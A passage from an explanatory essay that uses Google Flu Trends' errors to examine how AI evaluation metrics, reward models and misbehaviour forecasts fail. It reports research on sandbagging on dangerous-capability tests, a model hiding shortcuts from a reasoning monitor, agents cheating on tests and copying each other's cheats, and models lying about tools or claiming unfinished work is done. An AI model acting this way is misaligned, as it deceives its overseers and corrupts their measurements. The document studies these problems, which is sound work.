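| Bowyer and colleagues' method | 1.5; 0.95 | 1.5; 0.91 | 10.5; 0.65 |
| AIPW | 2.4; 0.89 | 2.5; 0.84 | 2.9; 0.89 |
| Average of random questions | 2.8; 0.89 | 2.7; 0.85 | 3.1; 0.88 |

The test on new model families corresponds to Google's test on a held-out season. The models were unseen but similar in ability to the others, and the method passed easily. Someone who ran only this test would have had every reason to trust the method and would have chosen it, but it did worst on stronger models.

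Predictions of the models' ranking got worse, as did predictions of their scores, and the rank correlation fell from 0.95 to 0.65. Range restriction does not seem to explain this drop. The stronger models do have more similar scores, but the simple average was tested on the same models and its rank correlation hardly changed. Bowyer and colleagues used leaderboard results that Zhang and colleagues had prepared, so the two studies are not fully independent.

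Both studies used a hard test, because a new model is usually only a little better than the last one, rather than far above the models used for fitting. When Bowyer and colleagues fitted their method to the weakest 70% of models instead of the weakest half, its error on the top 30% fell to 7.6 points and its rank correlation rose to 0.74. Refitting with every new release would presumably help further, as it did with flu.

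These results apply most directly to metrics fitted to past models. An LLM judge evaluates the new model's own answers, so it has no fitted formula to go out of date. But a stronger model may be better at the task than the judge, which makes its answers harder to judge.

### Benchmarks built to match a ranking

*EvalBuilder* had five language models build cheap substitutes for two expensive benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1. Each builder had 16 hours to write about 50 tasks and a scoring program that would reproduce the expensive benchmark's ranking of models. It could see the true scores of seven models and revise its work any number of times. The researchers kept three more models hidden, then collected fresh answers from all ten.

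The worst case looks like severe overfitting. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's substitute for SWE-bench Verified put 70% of the pairs of visible models in the right order, but only three of the 22 pairs that included a hidden model. Guessing would get about 11 of those right. Other builders' substitutes did better on pairs with a hidden model than on visible pairs. Claude Opus 4.7's substitute for Terminal-Bench, for example, ordered 62% of the visible pairs correctly and 75% of the pairs with a hidden model.

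The ten substitutes averaged 56% accuracy on visible pairs and 51% on pairs with a hidden model. Most were therefore not much better than guessing even on the models their builders had studied, so they are weak evidence about whether a good correlation lasts. They are better evidence of how easily repeated tuning inflates a metric's accuracy. While GLM-5.2 was adjusting its scoring program for SWE-bench Verified, the program's accuracy on visible pairs reached 75%. In the final evaluation, which used new answers from the same seven models, it was 55%, although GLM-5.2 may have submitted a different version from the one that scored 75%.

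In *EvalBuilder*, accurate scores and an accurate ranking often didn't go together. The substitute with the smallest average error, 3 percentage points, put only 43% of all pairs of models in the right order. Six of the ten substitutes shrank the differences between models to less than half their true size. The study reports these errors only for all ten models together, so it doesn't show whether the scores were less accurate for the hidden models than for the others.

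## What happens when people respond to the measure?

GFT could overestimate flu if people searched for it more often for reasons other than illness. Google and its best-known critics both explain the 2012–13 overestimate this way, but they disagree about why searches changed.

### News coverage or changes to Google's search page

Copeland and colleagues at Google concluded that heavy news coverage had prompted worried people to search for flu. GFT already had a filter for such searches, which compared each query's latest count with its normal variation and removed sharp increases from the model. Google's engineers had known since 2008 that most news-driven spikes last three to seven days, and had designed the filter for spikes of that length. In 2012–13 the extra searches continued all season, and the filter failed to remove them. Because the model added up its queries, a surge in a few popular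 ones could raise the whole estimate.

Lazer and colleagues call the evidence for this explanation "tenuous". They doubt that coverage was heavier than during the bird flu scare of 2005–06 or the swine flu pandemic of 2009, when the same model did fairly well. Google published a chart comparing GFT's errors with the volume of flu news. The chart's axis starts in 2004, but the news data seem to start only in 2010, which leaves out both episodes. Google didn't release the news data or say where they came from.

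The comparison with earlier scares is weaker than it looks, because Google fitted the model partly to data from those periods. A better objection is that GFT's estimates had been too high since August 2011, well before the coverage that Google blamed.

Lazer and colleagues suspect that changes to Google's search page contributed to GFT's errors. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun suggesting related searches, so someone who looked up flu might be prompted to search for flu treatments. In February 2012 it reported that it was listing possible diagnoses for people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough", which may have led more of them to look up how flu differs from a cold. Lazer and colleagues used Google Correlate, a public tool for finding searches whose volume followed a given data series, and found that searches about flu treatments and about the differences between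 flu and a cold closely tracked GFT's errors.

This evidence is circumstantial too. Google never published GFT's list of queries, so outsiders couldn't check whether the affected searches were on it. Google reported 86 changes to its search service in June and July 2012 alone, so it is easy to find one that fits the timing of almost any error.

The weekly figures allow a rough comparison of the two explanations. A lasting change to the search page should inflate GFT's estimates by a fairly steady factor. GFT's estimate was 1.64 times CDC's figure in the first week of 2012. The ratio was 1.30 in the week of 23 December 2012, then rose to 1.85 and 2.33 over the next two weeks. A change made months earlier can't easily explain such a fast rise, but a surge of news could. Product changes may therefore have caused the persistent overestimate, and news coverage may have caused the jump in January,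 though nobody has shown this directly.

The uncertainty matters because Google's 2013 revision relied on the news explanation. The new model used a separate measure of flu news to reduce the influence of certain queries when coverage was heavy. Lazer and colleagues had six weeks of estimates from both the old and new models. The two sets had a correlation of 0.962, and the new estimates were 12.4% lower on average. It was unclear whether the new model had captured the relationship between searches and flu better or had only lowered its estimates. Lazer and colleagues also warned that GFT might have problems in a season with both heavy news coverage and a lot of flu, as one would expect in a severe pandemic.

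### Blue teams and red teams

Lazer and colleagues use the term "blue team" dynamics for changes like those to the search page, where the company that runs a service changes it for business reasons and thereby alters the data that others use as a measurement. In "red team" dynamics, the people being measured manipulate the data for their own ends. For example, political campaigns have tried to make their candidates trend on Twitter because they know journalists watch the trends.

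Lazer and colleagues saw no sign of a red team in GFT's case, and it is hard to see who would have gained from a higher flu estimate. Searches prompted by news fit neither "red team" nor "blue team" well. The searchers wanted to know about flu, and most had probably never heard of GFT.

When Google launched GFT in 2008, the *New York Times* printed one of the model's queries, and Google immediately saw traffic on that query rise. The readers were probably just curious, but their searches counted as much as anyone else's. Copeland and colleagues cite this as a reason for keeping the list of queries secret, since they expected publication to skew the model and make it useless. Secrecy also prevented other researchers from finding out why the estimates were wrong.

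AI benchmarks involve the same trade-off. If the questions are public, anyone can check the results, but the questions can also end up in a model's training data. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 studies, describes a 2023 test of GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems that the site had added before 5 September 2021, but it solved none of the later ones. It had probably memorised the earlier answers, which can happen without anyone intending it.

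Unlike GFT's searchers, AI developers have a reason to care about the score. Eriksson and colleagues describe how companies use benchmark results to attract customers and investors. But the EU's AI Act uses benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks, so a developer might prefer its model to look less capable. In a 2024 study of deliberate underperformance, or "sandbagging", researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do worse on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping up their scores on harmless ones.

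A developer can also raise its leaderboard score without improving its model, by testing several versions and publishing only the best result. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions, and each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the ten ratings will be about 15 points too high on average. A competitor that submits only one version of an equally good model will usually rank lower. Outsiders often can't tell how a developer arrived at a score. One study that Eriksson and colleagues cite found that only four of 24 language model benchmarks provided scripts for replicating the results.

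### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who published an early version in 1975. The law applies to AI metrics because developers often train models to score well on them, but it doesn't explain GFT's errors, since nobody was trying to raise GFT's estimates.

Developers often do this with a reward model, which learns to predict which of two answers people will prefer. They then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is therefore much like an LLM judge whose score has become the target.

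In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this affects true quality. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the measure of true quality and called it the "gold" score. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate the larger one, using up to 90,000 comparisons between answers. They then optimised language models against the smaller models' scores in two ways. In best-of-*n*, a language model writes *n* answers and the one that the smaller reward model scores highest is chosen. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself is adjusted to earn higher scores.

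At first the gold score rose along with the imitation's score. Then the gold score fell while the imitation's score kept rising. For best-of-*n*, the change in the gold score followed

R = d × (α − β × d)

where d measures how far optimisation has moved the answers from those the model originally gave. (It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) α sets how quickly true quality improves at first, and β how quickly the improvement disappears. True quality peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would come at d = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Picking the best of ten would still be well on the safe side.

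Gao and colleagues set every reward model's average score to zero on the original answers and rescaled the imitation reward models with held-out data, so the gap between imitation and gold scores did not come from different starting levels. It appeared only as the language model's answers changed. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

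They also chose their formula from results with *n* up to 1,000, then checked that it held under more optimisation, with *n* up to 60,000. This was a harder test than Google's held-out season. The experiment's main weakness is that the "truth" was another reward model, which may share errors with its imitations in a way that people would not.

### Correlation before and after optimisation

In one simple case, a correlation measured before optimisation does predict what happens afterwards. Suppose a metric equals true quality plus independent random error, and both follow a bell curve. If you select answers that score 10 points above average, part of their lead is luck, and the share that is real equals the square of the correlation. With a correlation of 0.9, their true quality is 8.1 points above average. Gao and colleagues point out that if this were the only effect, true quality would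 never fall as the metric rose. It did fall in their experiments, so they think the main cause was that optimisation produced answers unlike any the reward model had learned from.

They give answer length as an example. Suppose an answer of L hundred words has a true quality of L × (10 − L), and a metric rewards length. The original model writes answers of 100, 200, 300 and 400 words, with true qualities of 9, 16, 21 and 24. The correlation between length and quality is 0.98, so the metric looks excellent. A developer then trains the model to maximise the metric, and its answers grow to 600, 700, 800 and 900 words, with true qualities of 24, 21, 16 and 9. The correlation is now −0.98. At 1,000 words, the quality is zero.

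Correlation can also stay high while the metric becomes useless as a measure of level. Suppose a judge scores every answer correctly, except that some irrelevant feature adds five standard deviations to the score. If one answer in 1,000 has this feature, regardless of its quality, the correlation between the judge's scores and true quality is still 0.99. Training on the judge's scores rewards the feature until every answer has it. Every score is then five standard deviations too high, but the correlation among the new answers is 1, so repeating the original validation would make the judge look slightly better than before.

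The error existed before optimisation but was too rare to affect the correlation much, and optimisation made it common. A correlation measured before training is therefore weak evidence about scores afterwards. The problem is harder for AI because news coverage raised flu searches without anyone trying to influence GFT, whereas training favours whatever raises the score, including the metric's mistakes.

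*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) found something similar in simulated tasks. It compared the reward that agents were trained on with the true reward in four environments, using 30 runs of each agent. The two rewards were negatively correlated in only one environment. Agents still pursued the training reward at the expense of the true one despite significant positive correlations. These correlations were lower after training but still high.

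*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a good stand-in for the true reward as one that correlates with it under a "base policy", meaning the behaviour before optimisation. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the stand-in leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. In a traffic simulation, average speed correlated with shorter commutes when cars behaved like typical human drivers, but cars that optimised average speed did worse on the true objective than those drivers.

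The definition suggests a cautious way to use a correlation. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) assume that a developer knows only how strongly the reward correlates with the truth. Many rewards fit any given correlation, so the researchers train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of them. Their agents had better worst-case results than agents trained with an earlier method that assumed a single fixed reward.

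More human data also helps, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the imitation experiment with newer models and up to 300,000 comparisons. It found that the achievable improvement grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from 1,000 comparisons to a million would increase it by only about 41%. The paper also proves, for a simplified model of the problem, that no way of using the comparisons can make the improvement grow faster than this.

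The timing of human judgments may matter as much as their quantity. Gao and colleagues calculate that collecting fresh judgments and retraining the reward model between rounds of optimisation should reduce the loss. This is the AI equivalent of recalibrating GFT during the flu season. Their calculation assumes that every round behaves like the first, an assumption they had not tested.

### When the model hides its shortcuts

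Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and cautioned that their results might not hold for models that could. More recent models can respond to a measure in ways that make the response harder to detect.

In October 2026 Google described a small training run that had accidentally penalised a model for shortcuts in its written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training. But features of the model's solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

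Anyone using those terms to monitor the model would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour was getting worse. If the features are a fair guide to how many shortcuts the model took, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. Yet the terms would probably have passed validation at the start of training, when the model mentioned almost 89% of its shortcuts. In a comparable run without visible reasoning, such mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. The run was not part of any production model, so the figures don't show how often Google's released models do this.

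AI agents can also learn shortcuts from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. When the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. When agents saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

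A test that validates a metric on agents working separately could miss most of the cheating that occurs once they share their work. The errors wouldn't average out over many agents, because the agents copy the same cheat. News coverage had a similar effect on GFT by leading many people to search for flu at once.

Google's flu team could not stop the public from reading about flu, but AI developers can keep a metric out of training. Google's policy is not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the accidental run as an example of why. Keeping a metric out of training protects it only partly, because a team that keeps whichever changes improve the metric still selects for its errors, as best-of-*n* does, but more slowly.

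## Is there an independent figure to check an AI metric against?

Every week, CDC published the percentage that GFT was estimating, so anyone could work out how wrong GFT was. Winstein's January 2013 chart only required subtracting one public series from another. Most AI metrics have no independent figure like CDC's to check them against, and this is probably the difference that most limits GFT as a precedent. But CDC's figure had faults, and some AI metrics do have a comparable figure.

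### Faults in the clinics' figures

Some clinics report late, and CDC adds their data as they arrive. Its figure for a week is therefore not final for at least two or three weeks, and occasionally it changes months later. Kandula and Shaman therefore compared GFT's errors with those of CDC's first reports, which were all officials had to act on. The result depends on the place. Nationally, leaving out 2012–13, the first reports had an RMSE of about 0.18 percentage points and GFT had one of about 0.37. In the region that includes California, both had an RMSE of about 0.83 points. In the Southeast, GFT's mean squared error was 7.6 times that of the first reports.

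CDC published no ILI figures for individual states until the 2017–18 season, two years after GFT had closed. When Kandula and Shaman could check GFT's state estimates, they found much larger errors than in the surrounding regions, especially in states with fewer than six million people. While GFT was running, outsiders could have detected these errors only in states that had their own figures, such as Utah.

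More fundamentally, ILI is not the same as flu. In studies that tested patients with ILI during the flu season, between 20% and 70% had the virus. *Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States* (Ortiz, Zhou and colleagues, 2011) therefore compared GFT with the share of flu tests that about 140 laboratories reported as positive. Over 166 weeks from 2003 to 2008, the correlation with the laboratory data was 0.85 for CDC's ILI figure and 0.72 for GFT. GFT's correlation with the ILI figure was 0.94, but Google had fitted the model to most of those weeks. For the 2007–08 season, the paper reproduced Google's average regional correlation of 0.97 with ILI and found one of 0.87 with the laboratory data.

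If GFT had been linked to the laboratory results only through ILI, its correlation with them would have been about 0.80 (0.94 × 0.85). The actual correlation was lower, which suggests that GFT gave other winter illnesses more weight than the ILI figure did. That would fit Lazer and colleagues' description of GFT as partly a winter detector.

The laboratory data cannot show how far off GFT's level was, because they measure the share of tests that were positive, while GFT estimated a share of doctor visits. The share of positive tests also depends on whom doctors choose to test. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) point out in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that case counts depend on both the number of infections and the proportion detected. A hundred recorded cases could mean 1,000 infections of which doctors found a tenth, or 500 of which they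 found a fifth, and more counts of the same kind can't show which is right.

GFT was checked against an imperfect proxy for flu, but one that had a clear unit, came out every week, was free to Google and didn't depend on searches.

### What could play this part for AI

A few AI metrics can be checked against data that already exist for other reasons. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compares the answers of nine models that simulate survey participants with the answers real people gave. Its results are in natural units, so on one test a value of +0.22 means a model repeats its answers 22 percentage points more often than people do.

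Usually somebody has to produce the reference. The table lists the main options, with typical delays.

| Reference | Unit | When it arrives | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic reports, for GFT | Share of doctor visits | Six days after the week ends | CDC and the clinics |
| Expert ratings | Points on a scale, or share of answers judged correct | Days or weeks after the model answers | The developer or researchers |
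| Decisions by people who use the work | Share of work accepted | Days to months | The users, or evaluators who hire them |
| Trials of real outcomes | Hours, test scores, illnesses | Months or years | Research funders or the institution using the AI |
| Rates observed after release | Incidents per 100,000 messages | Weeks after release | The developer |

Expert ratings are most convincing when experts judge something well defined. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of an AI system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The disease has visible signs, so eye doctors' labels are a sensible reference for detecting it, although they don't show whether the system should guide treatment in a particular clinic. By contrast, a rating of an essay's quality from 1 to 10 has no meaning outside the scale, and a judge's bias in points is only a bias relative to the raters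 it is compared with. Raters can also agree because they share a prejudice. Mukundan and colleagues mention the example of labels for toxic language, which are affected by the writer's dialect.

Experts can produce a usable level if they count a specific fault. Some companies advertised AI tools for legal research as free of hallucinations (invented facts or sources), based on how the tools worked. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, cites a later evaluation that found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries. That figure directly contradicts the advertising, which a correlation could not have done.

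Users' decisions are closer to what matters, but they aren't a fixed standard either. The maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had once accepted. People also see the consequences only of what they accept. As Mukundan and colleagues point out, an employer learns almost nothing about how the applicants it rejected would have performed. A programmer who discards an AI's code rarely finds out whether it would have worked.

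Users may not notice a fault. OpenAI has AI judges look for past ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened, and then consider whether the model did something wrong. This can lead reviewers to problems nobody reported, but it will miss users who were misinformed and stayed happy.

Trials that measure real outcomes come closest to showing whether an AI system is useful. In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) want evaluators to measure how much a system changes what a person can do. They describe 28 cases in which systems with good test results disappointed in practice. One is a widely used hospital model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had done well in internal validation, but it missed 67% of cases while raising an alarm for 18% of patients. Random alarms for 18% of patients would have caught about 18% of cases, so the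 model, which caught 33%, did less than twice as well as chance. Because all 28 cases are disappointments, they can't show how often systems disappoint.

Even an outcome in natural units can be the wrong one to use. Health spending is recorded in dollars, but it understates the needs of people with poor access to care, and a system that used cost as a measure of need enrolled too few Black patients. The result also depends on which scores are compared. Suppose a student scores 50 before a course, 80 during it with an AI's help, and 55 afterwards without it. The gain is 30 points if the aim is to complete the exercises, but 5 if the aim is to learn. Mondal and Bhardwaj want evaluators to distinguish between these two aims.

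### Forecasts checked after release

The last row of the table is the most like GFT, because a developer can forecast how often a model will misbehave and then count how often it does. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took recent conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the same grader checked the new model's real conversations.

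OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Across three releases combined, the forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically have been forecast as about 15 or 7. The table shows five of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, in incidents per 100,000 replies.

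| Behaviour | Forecast | Previous model's rate | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Claiming unfinished work is done | 281.2 | 256.0 | 259.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. This happened 21 times as often as forecast. Williams and colleagues say that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

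The previous model's rate is the baseline here, as last week's CDC figure was for GFT, and it is just as hard to beat. Across all 20 categories for GPT-5.4, the correlations calculated from the published rates are 0.88 for the forecast and 0.87 for reusing the old rate. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both. Some kinds of misbehaviour are over 100 times as common as others, so any method that roughly separates the common kinds from the rare ones will get a high correlation. On the measure the team had registered in advance, the forecasts were not better overall (p = 0.66).

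The simulations did better on large changes, with the closer forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers care most about these changes, but nobody knows before release which categories will have them. For disallowed content, such as hate or sexual material, the simulations also correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes across the three releases. OpenAI's usual test, which reuses prompts that had caused trouble before, got seven right.

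The team froze its GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the outcomes. The reference still needed a correction because someone had copied the previous model's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. This error had made the forecasts look better by comparison.

The observed rate is only partly independent of the forecast, because the conversations are new but the graders are the same. If a grader misses half of all lies, both the forecast and the observed rate will be half the true rate, so they will still match. The comparison tests whether simulated conversations resemble real ones, but not whether the graders recognise misbehaviour. OpenAI relies on earlier validation for that. It is a bit like checking a forecast of GFT's next estimate against GFT instead of against the clinics.

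GFT's critics could use CDC's figures without asking Google, whereas OpenAI's conversations are private. The team also tried forecasting from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Those forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent data. Outsiders could therefore make a rough forecast, but they would still need OpenAI to tell them the outcome.

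### Behaviour too rare to count

OpenAI says simulation can't measure behaviour that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a paper from Anthropic, proposes a way to estimate such risks from a small test. A language model can answer the same request differently each time, so every request has some probability of producing a harmful answer, even if the first few answers are refusals. The riskiest request in a large set will usually have a higher probability than the riskiest in a small one. The researchers found that this maximum grows in a regular way as the set gets larger.

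If p is the probability that the riskiest request works, each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies −ln p by roughly the same factor. For example, if the riskiest of 100 requests works 0.1% of the time and the riskiest of 1,000 works 1% of the time, −ln p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. Reducing it by another third gives 3.1 for 10,000 requests, a probability of about 4.6%, and the next step gives about 13% for 100,000. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten riskiest requests in the test.

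The researchers checked the forecasts against larger samples. When they used 900 requests to predict the riskiest of 90,000, the forecast for dangerous chemical and biological information was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all sample sizes, the forecasts had an average absolute error below two percentage points, but their average error on a logarithmic scale was 1.7, or a factor of 50. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so a forecast could be off by a large factor and still miss by less than a percentage point.

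That test measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. A smaller, more realistic test looked for a telltale keyword anywhere in the answer. Its average logarithmic error was 0.17, or a factor of about 1.5, but its absolute error was 17 percentage points because the probabilities were much higher. A 50-fold error matters to a developer planning for a billion requests, even when the probability is small.

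Jones and colleagues used a bigger sample of the same artificially generated requests as their reference, not real use. They did not study what happens when real users ask for different things, and people trying to misuse a model will adapt to it.

### Running the model again

Both studies use a tester's ability to give a model the same task thousands of times, or to change one condition and keep the rest the same. Flu researchers cannot rerun January 2013 without the news coverage, which is why Google and its critics still disagree about what went wrong.

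Williams and colleagues could separate the causes of their errors. They had GPT-5.4 answer again in conversations it had already had with users. The users' messages were unchanged, so any difference in the rate of misbehaviour had to come from the simulation, for instance because a web search returned different results. They then swapped in the older conversations to see how much users' messages mattered. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The bad forecast for calculator hacking therefore looks like an engineering problem that OpenAI can probably fix.

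Rerunning a test helps only if the model behaves during it as it would in normal use. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations were tests, it classified 99% to 100% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Repeating a recognisable test gives a more precise estimate of how the model behaves in tests, which may differ from how it behaves in normal use. Reruns also don't add human judgments of the answers they produce.

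### A level depends on its definition

The CDC's definition of ILI fixed what GFT's percentage was meant to measure. AI evaluators choose their own definitions, and the same answers can produce very different scores depending on the definition. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam. The questions come in families of four close variants.

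The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated tries and variants, and scored 100% when one success in four was enough. These figures are compatible, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with each try independent of the others, will get four in a row right about 89% of the time.

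None of the three figures is the true level, because the relevant figure depends on how the AI is used. Someone who can see at a glance that an answer is wrong, and ask again, may care most about the 100%. Someone who leaves an AI agent to work through a list unattended needs the 85.8%, or a lower figure if the list is long. Kelly and colleagues also picked questions on which a failure by a leading model would be surprising, so even the single-try figure isn't an error rate for everyday use.

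### Evidence for each claim

In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue that each claim based on a test score needs its own evidence, because the score is not valid or invalid in itself. The further the claim goes beyond what the test measured, the more evidence it needs. If a model solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, it is reasonable to expect that it can also solve textbook linear algebra exercises, but the same result only weakly supports the claim that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert.

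Salaudeen and colleagues call the textbook score a criterion, meaning something an evaluator can measure directly. They call mathematical reasoning a construct, which an evaluator can only infer from indirect signs. An independent figure can exist for a criterion, such as GFT's target, the percentage of visits to ILINet clinics for flu-like illness, or the share of patches that maintainers accept. No later figure will settle a model's true "helpfulness" or "reasoning", because people first have to agree on what counts as either.

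Reynolds adds that evidence for two steps of an argument may not be evidence for the whole. For example, a developer might show that a model answers legal questions well when given the relevant text, and a law firm might show that its lawyers produce good memos with an AI research tool. The first study doesn't support the second if the tool, the questions and the human review are all different. Reynolds also notes that usually no one party sees every step, since developers run the benchmarks and their customers see the work.

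Correlations have the same weakness, and it is possible to say exactly how bad it is. If x and y have a correlation of a, and y and z have a correlation of b, then the correlation between x and z can be anything in the range

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

GFT had a correlation of 0.94 with ILI, and ILI had a correlation of 0.85 with the laboratory tests. Given those two figures, the correlation between GFT and the laboratory tests could have been anywhere from 0.62 to 0.98. It was 0.72, in the lower half of that range. If the first two correlations are both 0.7, the third can be anywhere from −0.02 to 1. An LLM judge's scores could therefore have a correlation of 0.7 with experts' ratings, and those ratings a correlation of 0.7 with how patients fare, while the judge's scores had no correlation with how patients fare.
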